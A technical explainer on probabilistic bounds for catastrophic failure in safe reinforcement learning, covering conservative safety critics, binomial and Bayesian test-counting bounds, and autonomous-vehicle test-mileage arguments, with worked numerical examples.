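# Conservative upper bounds on failure probability in learned safety estimates: what can be guaranteed and under which assumptions

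## What a bound on failure probability says

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favor actions that earn more reward. Trial and error is a problem when errors can do serious damage. For example, a robot that learns to walk by falling over may break before it has learned much. Researchers in safe exploration try to keep such accidents rare during training. The field's most ambitious results are upper bounds on failure probability, meaning proofs that the chance of a catastrophic failure stays below some number.

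One family of these proofs uses a deliberately high estimate of the failure probability. If the estimate is always above the true probability, and the agent keeps the estimate below a limit, then the true probability is below the limit too. Guaranteeing that the estimate is always high enough is hard, because the agent has to learn it from limited data.

### A robot that may fall

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated Laikago, a four-legged robot, to walk as fast as possible without falling. At each time step, the policy, here a neural network, picks an action that moves the robot's joints. It bases this choice on the robot's state, which is roughly the position and motion of its body and legs. An episode is one run from a starting state and lasts up to 500 steps, ending early if the robot falls.

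Besides a reward for speed, the robot gets a failure signal of 1 if it has fallen and 0 if it has not. Near-falls also get 0. A replay buffer stores the state, action, next state, reward and failure signal from each step. A second network, the safety critic, is trained on this buffer to estimate the probability that the robot will fall later in the episode if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy afterwards. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train the critic to err on the high side, which makes its estimate conservative. The designer also sets a safety limit, χ (chi), which is the largest acceptable failure probability. In the paper's main comparison, χ was 0.03.

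The failure probability of a policy is the expected sum of the failure signals over an episode:

V = E[C(s₀) + C(s₁) + C(s₂) + …] = P(the episode ends in a fall)

Here C(s) is the failure signal in state s. The second equality holds only because a fall ends the episode, so the sum is either 0 or 1. In tasks where an agent can enter an unsafe state and leave it, the two quantities can differ. A robot that strays off its path in 3% of episodes, and stays off for 100 steps each time, has a 0.03 chance of straying but an expected count of 3 unsafe steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains how such limits relate. A limit on the expected count implies the same limit on the chance of any unsafe step, because the chance can never exceed the count, but a limit on the chance does not imply the same limit on the count.

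Discounting causes a similar gap. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a signal that arrives t steps in the future by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1 (Bharadhwaj and colleagues use 0.99). A robot that fell only at step 500 of every episode would have a failure probability of 1 but a discounted value of about 0.007, well below a limit of 0.03. A bound on the discounted sum is therefore weaker than a bound on the probability of falling, and can be much weaker for late failures.

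### Two probabilities in one claim

Suppose the data support the claim that, with 95% confidence, the robot falls in at most 3% of its walking episodes under this policy. Readers often confuse the two probabilities in this claim, the 95% confidence level and the 3% bound on the failure rate.

The 3% is the limit χ on the probability of failure in future episodes, which vary in where the robot starts, which action the policy draws, and how each foot lands. The 95% is the confidence level, 1 − ω, with ω (omega) equal to 0.05. It accounts for chance in the data already collected. In any finite sample, the robot may have stayed upright more often than it usually would, and a bound calculated from that sample can be false. The probability of getting a false bound is at most ω. If the bound is false, the true failure probability could be anything above 3%, such as 4% or 60%.

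The chance of a fall in the next episode depends on both the 3% bound and ω, the 5% chance that the bound is wrong. In the worst case it is 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 1, or about 7.9%, and most of that comes from ω. For rare disasters, a bound of one in a million with 95% confidence still allows an overall failure probability of about one in twenty.

Reducing ω loosens the bound fairly little. In the theorem of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the allowance for sampling error grows with the square root of log(1/ω), so cutting ω from 0.05 to 0.0005 makes that allowance only about 1.6 times larger. A smaller ω makes the claim about the robot more trustworthy, but it does not make the robot less likely to fail.

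Even with a limit on the failure probability of each episode, a failure can become likely over the whole of training. If the probability of a fall is 3% per episode, the probability of at least one fall in 100 independent episodes is about 95%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, distinguish methods that drive the average chance of catastrophe per step to zero from methods that drive the total chance to zero, and they aim for the second. A low average may be enough for a simulated robot that can start again, but a machine that breaks the first time it falls needs a low total chance.

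### How much a bound covers

Bounds differ in scope as well as in size. Four forms recur in this literature:

- **For each state and action.** The critic's estimate is at least as high as the true failure probability for every pair.
- **On average.** The estimate is high enough after averaging over the actions the policy takes, and perhaps over the states it visits, but it may be too low for some of them.
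- **For one fixed policy.** The robot falls in at most 3% of episodes when this particular network controls it.
- **For every policy produced during training.** The limit holds for the first network, the last one and each one in between.

A bound that holds for every state and action also holds on average, and a bound that holds for every policy also holds for any single policy, but the converse is false in both cases.

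*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) shows how the first two forms differ. Its method errs on the low side when estimating future reward, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues flipped its sign to get a critic that errs on the high side about danger. The paper analyses two training rules. The first gives a bound for every action in every state that appears in the data. The second, which the safety critic uses, gives a tighter bound, but only on average over the policy's actions. It can fail for individual actions, especially those common in the data.

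Suppose that in some state the robot can take a short step, with a true failure probability of 0.02, or a long stride, with 0.30. Earlier policies often took long strides, so the buffer contains many of them, but the current policy takes one only 10% of the time. Its true average failure probability is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048. If the critic estimates 0.10 for the short step and 0.05 for the long stride, its average estimate is 0.095, almost twice the true value. The critic is therefore conservative on average, but it underestimates the long stride's failure probability by a factor of six. A robot that used the critic to pick the safer action would always choose the long stride and fail with probability 0.30 in that state. A bound on the average under one policy gives no guarantee once the agent acts differently, and the critic is meant to change how the agent acts.

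Testing a single network thoroughly gives no information about the network that the next update will produce. If each update comes with its own bound, and each bound has at most a 0.05 probability of being wrong, then the only general guarantee for 20 updates together is that all the bounds hold with a probability of at least 1 − 20 × 0.05, which is zero. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot to walk and give a guarantee that covers all policies up to update K at once. The confidence of this guarantee falls linearly with K, but requiring more confidence at each update can offset the loss. By their formula, 95% confidence over 1,000 updates takes at most 2.6 times as many trial runs per update as 95% confidence for a single update.

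Bharadhwaj and colleagues claim that their bound holds "during every policy update iteration" with probability at least 1 − ω. Their proof covers one update, from an old policy to a new one, so the cautious reading is that ω applies to each update separately. Under that reading, a claim about the whole training run needs a correction like the one Mestres and colleagues make.

Wachi and colleagues also sort algorithms by whether safety is guaranteed during training, only after training has converged, or not at all. Many of the best-known methods fall into the last group. The survey puts the conservative safety critic there too, even though its paper offers a theorem about every update. The survey does not explain this classification, but it leaves the theorem's standing open to question.

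### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Any bound on the failure probability of a robot that learns as it goes must assume something about the robot or the ground it walks on.

Before the robot's first fall, every failure signal in the replay buffer is 0. A critic that predicts zero danger everywhere fits these data perfectly, and so does one that predicts high danger in every state the robot has not yet tried. The data therefore cannot distinguish a robot that will never fall from one that has not fallen yet. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept the consequence that an agent learning purely online, from a failure signal alone, must fail a few times.

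A failure signal that arrives only after the fact is part of the trouble, but a richer signal would not remove it. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study about the simplest control problem there is. A single number x, which could be the robot's lean away from upright, changes by the rule

next x = a·x + b·u + noise

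where u is the correction that the controller applies. The lean must stay within a fixed range, and the controller does not know a or b. Whatever u it picks, some value of a is large enough to throw the next x out of range, as long as x is not exactly zero. (At exactly zero, doing nothing is safe for one step. Then the noise moves x, and the argument applies.) So with no prior knowledge, no rule for choosing u is safe for every possible a and b. Schiffer and Janson therefore assume known ranges for a and b, and a known starting controller that keeps x inside the limits with a little room to spare. They add that if nobody can identify any safe controller at the outset, safe learning is clearly impossible.

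In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for far more general systems. They want to keep expected cost within a limit for every policy the agent runs, in every episode, and they note that nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Among other things, they assume that the true dynamics differ from a known prior model by no more than a known amount, and that at least one policy is safe for every system within that distance. The assumptions in model-based methods like this one are explicit, so an engineer can dispute them.

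Asking for help does not remove the need for assumptions either. Plaut and colleagues consider an agent that can consult a mentor who always knows a safe action. They prove that, in the worst case, if the agent consults the mentor in only a vanishing share of rounds, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in another. With 10,000 sections, a million rounds, 1,000 questions to the mentor, and a risk of at most 1 in 20,000 for each wrong choice, the agent has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of those. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would be certain to avoid it. Plaut and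 colleagues also give an algorithm that avoids this result, but it requires that the mentor's behaviour belong to a known class of policies simple enough to learn, and that advice carry over between similar situations.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' proof assumes that the trained critic overestimates danger on average, although they present their method as needing only the failure signal. For the reason above, a buffer with few or no falls in it is not enough to establish that assumption.

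### Approximation error, distribution shift and vacuous bounds

Function approximation error is the gap between the true function and the one that a network of limited form learns from limited data. The critic should output the true failure probability or a higher value, but a partly trained network may output almost any value. Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw quite a few falls early in training even with χ set to 0, and they attribute them to this error. Kumar and colleagues leave this error out of their main analysis by assuming that the learner can represent each successive estimate exactly. In an appendix, they extend the averaged bound to some kinds of network.

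Distribution shift is a difference between the situations that supplied the data and those in which the agent uses the estimate. If the buffer holds mostly slow walking and the policy has begun to trot, the data have poor coverage of the states and actions the policy will visit, so the critic's estimates for trotting are based on little or no evidence. To keep the old data relevant, many algorithms limit how far the policy may change in one update, a restriction known as a trust region.

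A vacuous bound is true but carries no information. For example, a proof that the failure probability is below 3 rules nothing out, because a probability never exceeds 1. Serious theorems can also give vacuous bounds. The bound of Bharadhwaj and colleagues includes a term that allows for the change from one policy to the next. That term is about 2,800 with the settings they used in training and the only value they can guarantee in advance for one of the bound's constants. The theorem also subtracts a term for the critic's overestimate, which would have to cancel nearly all of the 2,800 for the bound to drop below 1.

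A loose or even vacuous bound is not evidence that the robot is dangerous. Mestres and colleagues report that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they achieved in practice, and that their experiments did not meet some of the theorem's conditions, including the required number of trial runs. The evidence that their humanoid is safe therefore comes mostly from the recorded trials.

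## Bounds from counting failures in tests

The simplest way to bound a failure probability is to freeze the policy, run it n times, count the failures and calculate a bound from the count. This method needs no critic. The bound applies only to that policy's failure probability, averaged over the situations in the test. Failures are not discounted, so a fall at step 500 counts as much as a fall at step 1.

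The calculation assumes that falls in different runs are independent, that the policy and the robot stay the same throughout, and that the starting states and the ground vary in the test as they will in use. It does not depend on how the policy works, how accurate any network is, or what physics governs the robot.

### When no run fails

If the true failure probability is p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose the robot has just completed n runs without a fall. If p were large, such a clean record would have been very unlikely, so the engineer rejects every p that gives it a probability below ω. The largest p that survives is the bound:

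p ≤ 1 − ω^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, ω is 0.05 and its natural logarithm is about −3, which makes the bound close to 3/n.

In the walking example, the robot needs 99 episodes without a fall to bring the upper bound on its failure probability below the limit of 0.03. To bring the bound below 1 in 10,000, it needs 29,956 such episodes, which would take about three weeks of continuous walking at one minute each. Raising the confidence to 99% increases that number to about 46,000. Making the limit ten times stricter multiplies the number of episodes by ten.

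A policy can be well within the limit and still fail this test. A policy whose true failure probability is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, has only a 74% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure.

### When some runs fail

A failure during the test does not end the calculation. If k of the n runs fail, the engineer looks for the failure probability U at which a count of k or fewer would have had probability ω:

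Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n − i) = ω

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick which i runs fail. The solution U is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and with k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure formula. It is exact in that it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. The bound is false only if the probability of k or fewer failures was below ω, and a count that low occurs with probability at most ω.

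If the robot falls twice in 100 episodes, the observed rate is 2% but the 95% bound is 6.2%. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the runs needed grow with the number of failures as follows:

| Failures in the test | Runs needed for a 95% bound of 1 in 10,000 | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 1 in 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 1 in 31,500 |
| 10 | 170,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 100 | 1.18 million | 1 in 11,800 |

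The engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance. If the engineer plans 30,000 runs but, when exactly one fails, continues to 47,400 and uses the second row of the table, a policy whose failure probability is exactly 1 in 10,000 has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing is then 7.6% instead of 5%, and more extensions raise it further. An engineer who wants the option of extending the test has to divide ω between the planned stopping points.

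### Why Hoeffding's inequality costs so much more

Many proofs in learning theory use a more general tool, Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the true mean exceeds the observed mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to ω gives a margin of

ε = √(ln(1/ω) / 2n)

A margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence requires about 1.5 million runs, even if none of them fails. The zero-failure formula gives a bound of 0.001 at the same confidence after about 3,000 runs without a failure, 500 times fewer. For 0.0001, the two requirements are about 150 million and 30,000 runs.

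When failures are rare, a theorem that relies on Hoeffding's inequality can require hundreds of times more data than the binomial calculation, because the inequality has to hold for every distribution between 0 and 1. That includes a fair coin flip, whose variance of 1/4 is the largest possible. A robot that falls once in a thousand runs has a variance of only about 0.001, and the binomial calculation accounts for this smaller variance.

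The inequality is still useful when the outcome is not yes or no. For example, it can bound the expected number of unsafe steps in a 500-step episode, where the count can be anything from 0 to 500. Estimating that expectation to within one step takes about 374,000 episodes.

### Certifying a thousand policies

Each new policy needs its own failure count. To cover K policies at once, the engineer can allow each test an error probability of ω/K, so that the K error probabilities add up to at most ω. This works even if each new policy depends on earlier test results, as long as every policy is tested on fresh runs.

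With 1,000 policies and 95% confidence overall, each test may be wrong with probability 0.00005. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 then takes about 99,000 failure-free runs per policy, or 99 million in total. The stricter confidence level multiplies the number of runs per policy by only 3.3. The rest of the increase comes from needing a separate set of runs for each policy.

If the engineer doesn't know how many updates there will be, they can give the k-th policy a share of 6ω/(π²k²). These shares never add up to more than ω, however long training lasts. The thousandth policy then needs about 173,000 runs without a failure.

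A policy with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 has only a 37% chance of completing 99,000 runs without a failure, and a thousand such policies would almost never all do so. The engineer would therefore have to allow some failures, use the exact bound, and run each policy more times. At that failure rate, even the original 99 million runs would include about 990 falls. In a simulator these falls use only computing time, but on a physical robot they would cause far more damage than the limit was meant to permit.

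Redesigning a robot after it fails can hide the problem of repeated testing. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) points out that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the old failure data obsolete and leaves only failure-free data. If 20 successive versions all have a failure probability exactly at the limit, and each takes a fresh test at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The failure-free record of that version would look just as good as the record of a version that was actually safer than the limit.

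### Test miles for autonomous cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this arithmetic to autonomous cars, treating every mile as one run with the same small chance of a death. The rate on US roads in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

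That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing any improvement at 95% confidence. If they were 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars nearly 10,000 years. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human fatality rate as known and constant, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. Allowing for that uncertainty would increase the required mileage.

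They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries, and that developers would need other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing. One such method is importance sampling, which makes rare failures more common in a test and corrects the count afterwards. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), accurate measurement may be impossible until a great many autonomous cars are already on the roads.

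Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, made the same argument in aerospace almost a quarter of a century before the paper. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, complains that the paper cites neither pair.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance required by the 2016 calculation. The calculation also requires that no fatality occur and that the cars stay the same, but companies update their cars over time.

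Less severe crashes happen often enough to estimate their rate from counts. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction. This implies about 185 crashes against an expected 1,026, a difference far too large to be due to chance. More miles of the same kind would not show whether the human benchmark is a fair match for these roads, or how well an average over several years of software versions describes the current one.

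### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's method ignores what engineers knew before the road test. For example, the car may have done well in simulation, or it may have a simple emergency system verified by conventional means. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which it then updates with the test results. But when the tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and engineers can rarely justify the whole shape.

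Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The engineer states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method gives the result for the worst prior consistent with them.

Suppose the engineer is willing to say only that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ. The limit to be shown is p, which is larger than ε. After n failure-free miles, the lowest probability that the rate is within the limit is

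θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The worst prior puts the trusted probability θ exactly at ε, the highest failure rate the stated belief allows for it, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. A rate just above p is the hardest unacceptable rate to rule out by testing because it is the most likely to produce a test record with no failures.

In one worked example, an engineer wants 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver, based on the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The developers aimed for a rate 100 times lower. If the engineer starts out 90% confident that they achieved it, the car must drive 69 million miles without a fatality, a quarter of the 275 million needed when the calculation uses only the test miles. If the engineer starts out only 10% confident, the car needs 476 million fatality-free miles.

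The difference is easier to see in odds, where a belief of 95% is 19 to 1. The confident engineer starts at 9 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds, while the doubtful engineer starts at 1 to 9 and needs the test to multiply them by 171. The two methods require the same mileage when the prior confidence is about one half. The saving of 206 million miles therefore comes entirely from the 90% prior confidence, and reviewers of the safety case should spend most of their time on where that number came from.

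The 95% also has a different meaning in the Bayesian calculation. It is the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, given the engineer's beliefs and this test record, whereas in the counting bounds it is how often the procedure would give a true bound over repeated tests. No amount of testing can support a limit lower than ε, because the engineer has stated no beliefs that distinguish between rates below ε.

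Failures greatly increase the test mileage this method requires. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the claim is that the car is 20% safer than human drivers, and the record contains 43 deaths. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles to support the claim, and the conservative one requires 79 billion. Much of the difference comes from a second belief that the engineer states, that the true rate cannot be below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. Once deaths have occurred, the worst prior places the trusted 90% of the probability at that floor, where even one death would be almost inconceivable. Each further death then adds about 1.8 billion miles. A higher floor would reduce this added mileage, so the choice of floor, which hardly matters for a clean record, becomes a major assumption once the record includes failures.

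### Runs that are not independent

Failures often cluster. A car may make a series of mistakes when driving conditions change suddenly, and an error that corrupts a program's internal state can cause further errors. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative method to dependent runs. Their model has two unknowns: the overall probability that a run fails, and the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. The runs are independent when the two are equal. The engineer states how confident they are that the runs are positively or negatively dependent, and the method again finds the worst prior.

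In this model, a robot could fail in 1 run out of 1,000 overall, ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000, with a 99% chance after each failure that the next run also fails. Its failures would then come in clusters of about 100, with long clean stretches between them. This robot would pass the test of 30,000 clean runs about 74% of the time, whereas it would have practically no chance of passing if its runs were independent.

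Salako and Zhao find that testing can be futile. If the engineer's initial confidence is too low, a growing record of failure-free runs will eventually reduce confidence that the system is reliable enough. This can happen because an extremely long clean record becomes evidence for an unsafe system whose failures come in rare, long clusters over a fairly safe one with independent failures, which should have failed by then. In some scenarios, a record with a few failures gives more confidence than a perfect one, because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

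The independence assumption can be too optimistic, but Salako and Zhao find that it supports conservative claims in some cases. The assumption is most plausible when the system and its surroundings reset completely between runs. A simulator can reset both at the start of every episode, but wear in a physical robot's joints may carry over from one episode to the next.

### Different claims and incomplete records

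An operator may care more about whether the next m runs will all succeed than about a bound on the failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability that all m runs succeed, given an engineer's statement of how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges. Their solution applies whether or not past runs include failures.

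Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that a robot's failure probability is at most one in a million, and the robot has completed 30,000 runs without a failure. By their formula, the probability that the next 30,000 runs also succeed is at least 94.5%. The prior that gives this lower bound puts the remaining 10% of the probability on a failure probability of about 1 in 40,000. A higher failure probability would make future failures more likely, but the 30,000 successful runs would already have made it less credible.

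If the engineer instead reused the worst prior for showing a limit of 1 in 10,000, the answer would be 96.5%, which is too high, because the most conservative prior for one claim can be too optimistic for another.

All these methods need accurate failure records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to let a car carry out its planned movement or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger, but some logs record only that it failed, not how. With a plain count, such logs still give a valid upper bound on the probability of missing a danger, because a bound on all failures also covers missed dangers. In the conservative Bayesian model, however, each kind of failure has its own unknown probability, so the result depends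 on how many of each kind occurred. They find that claims based on the less detailed log can be dangerously optimistic even when the engineer tries to use it conservatively.

Labelling the failures can be difficult too. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, nobody can tell from the log whether there would have been a crash without braking. Someone has to reconstruct that case, usually in simulation, and the 2026 analysis assumes the resulting labels are correct. The same problem arises when a safety critic blocks a robot's long stride, because nobody sees whether the robot would have fallen.

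### When the system changes

Each learning update violates the assumption that the system is unchanged. Discarding all earlier evidence is safe but wasteful if the new version is nearly the same as the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of that evidence an engineer can keep. The engineer states a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method finds the worst joint prior for the two failure rates that is consistent with φ.

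The example continues with 90% prior confidence in the old version's safety and 69 million fatality-free miles. If the engineer is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the engineer's confidence in this is φ = 0.99, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at φ = 0.8 about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the engineer started with a direct 90% belief that the old version was safe but has only an 80% belief that the new one is no worse. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, where the assumption that test conditions match use no longer holds.

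A long history of improvement only weakly supports a high φ. Zhao and colleagues note that some updates make a system less reliable even when the overall trend is good, especially in systems with large learned components, and that a forecast based on the trend cannot reflect a bad update until failures appear. Doubts about individual updates also add up over a training run. If an engineer is 99.9% sure that each of 1,000 updates did no harm, the 0.1% doubts can total 100% in the worst case, leaving no confidence that all the updates were harmless.

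Counting failures suits a finished policy much better than one that is still learning, because each update requires a fresh count. Methods with a safety critic try to avoid recounting by reusing data from earlier policies.

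## Training a critic to overestimate danger

A safety critic can reuse old data because it learns from single steps rather than complete runs. Where the robot's foot lands depends on the state and the action, not on which policy chose the action, so a step in the replay buffer is still informative after the policy changes.

### How one fall reaches earlier states

Let Q(s, a) be the probability that the robot eventually falls if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Q is 1 if the robot has already fallen. Otherwise it equals the average of Q one step later:

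Q(s, a) = E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy picks there. This is a Bellman equation, which defines a long-run quantity in terms of its value one step later. To train the critic, the program takes a recorded step, computes the right-hand side from the critic's current estimates, and moves Q(s, a) towards the result, called the target.

Suppose a steady robot stumbles with probability 0.1, a stumbling robot tilts with probability 0.5, and a tilting robot falls with probability 0.5. Otherwise, at each stage, the robot stays safe for the rest of the episode. All estimates start at 0. The first pass over the buffer raises the estimate for tilting to 0.5, because half of the recorded steps from there end in a fall. The estimate for stumbling stays at 0, because its target still uses the old estimate for tilting. The second pass raises the estimate for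 stumbling to 0.25, and the third raises the estimate for steady walking to 0.025.

Each pass carries the failure signal back one step. If a fall began with a mistake 200 steps earlier, the signal takes about 200 passes to reach that mistake, and until then the critic rates the mistake as harmless. A half-trained critic therefore tends to underestimate danger even if its data are perfect.

### What discounting hides

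*Learning to be Safe*, by Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), introduced SQRL, a method built around a plain safety critic with no deliberate bias. Its recursion includes a discount factor:

Q(s, a) = C(s) + (1 − C(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here γ limits how far back the failure signal C(s) travels. Setting γ below 1 also gives the equation a single solution. If a robot walks in a loop and never falls, any constant Q around the loop, such as 0.7, satisfies the undiscounted equation, but only Q = 0 satisfies the discounted one.

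Discounting gives late failures almost no weight. At γ = 0.99, a fall 500 steps ahead keeps only about 0.7% of its weight. The discounted estimate is far below the true failure probability even when falls are spread over the whole episode. Suppose the robot has the same chance of falling at every step and falls in 10% of its 500-step episodes. An exact critic would output a danger of about 0.02 at the start of an episode, which is within a limit of 0.03.

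Every fall within 500 steps counts for at least γ^500 in the discounted value, so dividing that value by γ^500 gives a valid upper bound on the true failure probability. At γ = 0.99 this multiplies the value by 152, so a discounted value of 0.03 gives a bound of 4.6, which is vacuous. At γ = 0.999 the factor is only 1.65, but each pass may remove as little as 0.1% of the remaining error, compared with 1% at γ = 0.99. For the critic's output to bound the undiscounted probability, its overestimate must offset both the discount and the critic's own errors.

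A short fixed horizon avoids discounting. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) label each recorded state by whether a four-legged robot stayed upright for the next 25 steps, or half a second, and train the critic to predict that label. A 500-step episode contains 20 such windows, so a limit of 3% per episode allows a failure probability of about 0.15% per window. The critic does not predict falls beyond this horizon, but doubling the horizon made it too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

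### A critic that has to be exact

SQRL trains in two phases. The robot first practises where failures are tolerable, such as in simulation or at low speed, and the critic learns from the robot's falls. The robot then moves to a harder task, for instance walking at 0.4 metres per second after practising at 0.3. The policy proposes several actions, and the program discards those whose estimated danger exceeds a threshold ε. If all of them exceed ε, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimate.

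If the critic trains on old runs from an early, random policy, it can rate a careful action as dangerous because a reckless one followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent runs of the policy whose actions it filters. During practice, the robot also favours actions rated just below the threshold, which gives the critic more data near the boundary between accepted and rejected actions.

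They prove that the filtered policy's discounted failure probability is at most ε, under four assumptions that they make for the analysis but not in their experiments:

- After practice, the critic gives the exact failure probability for every state and action the robot has experienced.
- An action that can lead straight to failure does so with a probability above ε.
- The practice data cover the states and actions that come up in the new task.
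- Every safe state offers some action that can lead to another safe state.

The proof depends mostly on the assumption of exactness, since a program that has the true probabilities can reject the dangerous actions. The last assumption, as written, is weaker than the one the proof uses. An action with a 90% chance of causing a fall satisfies it, but the proof needs an action with an estimate below ε.

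No trained critic is exact, and a robot that looks for actions with low estimates tends to pick those whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose ten actions each have a true failure probability of 0.10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, with equal chance. The average error is zero, but the chance that all ten estimates are too high is only 1 in 1,024. The robot therefore almost always finds an action rated 0.05 and takes twice the estimated risk. The recursion then passes the low estimate back to earlier states. Bharadhwaj and colleagues draw up to 100 candidate actions and execute the one with the lowest estimate, which creates many chances to select an underestimate.

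In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) saw something similar with a robot arm pouring almonds into a pan. Their critic rated 50 candidate actions for safety, and the arm did better with the action rated tenth-safest than with the one rated safest. They attribute this to top-rated actions being more likely to lie outside the training data, where the ratings are unreliable.

### Reversing the sign of a penalty

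An agent that seeks high reward has the mirror-image problem, since it finds the actions whose reward its critic overestimates. Kumar and colleagues push reward estimates down by adding a penalty to the critic's training. With the sign of that penalty reversed, the safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues minimizes

α · (E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_π[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

E_data averages over the steps in the buffer, and E_π averages over the same states with actions drawn from the current policy π. The squared term pulls each estimate towards its Bellman target. The other two terms push estimates up for actions the current policy would take and down for actions in the buffer, and α sets how strongly they do so.

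If the critic is a table with one entry for each state and action, the minimum has an exact formula. For a given state, let β(a) be the share of the recorded actions that are a, and π(a) the probability that the current policy takes a. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(s, a) to zero gives

β(a) · (Q(s, a) − target) + α · (β(a) − π(a)) = 0

and therefore

Q(s, a) = target + α · (π(a)/β(a) − 1)

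Suppose that in some state 80% of the recorded actions are long strides and 20% are short steps, while the current policy takes each half the time. With α = 0.1, one update makes these changes:

| Action | Share in data (β) | Current policy (π) | Change to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stride | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.0375 |
| Short step | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.15 |
| Average over the current policy's actions | | | +0.056 |

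The estimate rises on average under the current policy but falls for the long stride. Averaged over the actions in the data, the change is exactly zero.

The formula contains no information about danger. It raises the estimate for any action that has become more common than it was in the data and lowers it for any action that has become rarer. If, as before, long strides fail with probability 0.30 and short steps with probability 0.02, the penalty works against the robot. Starting from correct targets, one update gives these estimates:

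| α | Long stride | Short step | Average under the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Above α = 0.15, the critic assigns the dangerous action a lower failure probability than the safe one. Raising α to be more cautious makes the critic's estimates more conservative on average, but it also makes the critic worse at ranking actions by safety.

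Bharadhwaj and colleagues used α = 0.5 in training and report nearly the same performance with 0.05 and 5. In the table, raising α a hundredfold makes the shift a hundred times larger, so their result suggests that the formula describes their neural network only loosely.

### When the overestimate disappears

Averaged over the current policy's actions, the change from one update is

α · Σ (π(a) − β(a))² / β(a)

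where the sum runs over the actions. It can never be negative, and it is zero only when π and β are the same. The penalty therefore adds nothing when the data come from exactly the policy in use, even if there are few data and the estimates are poor.

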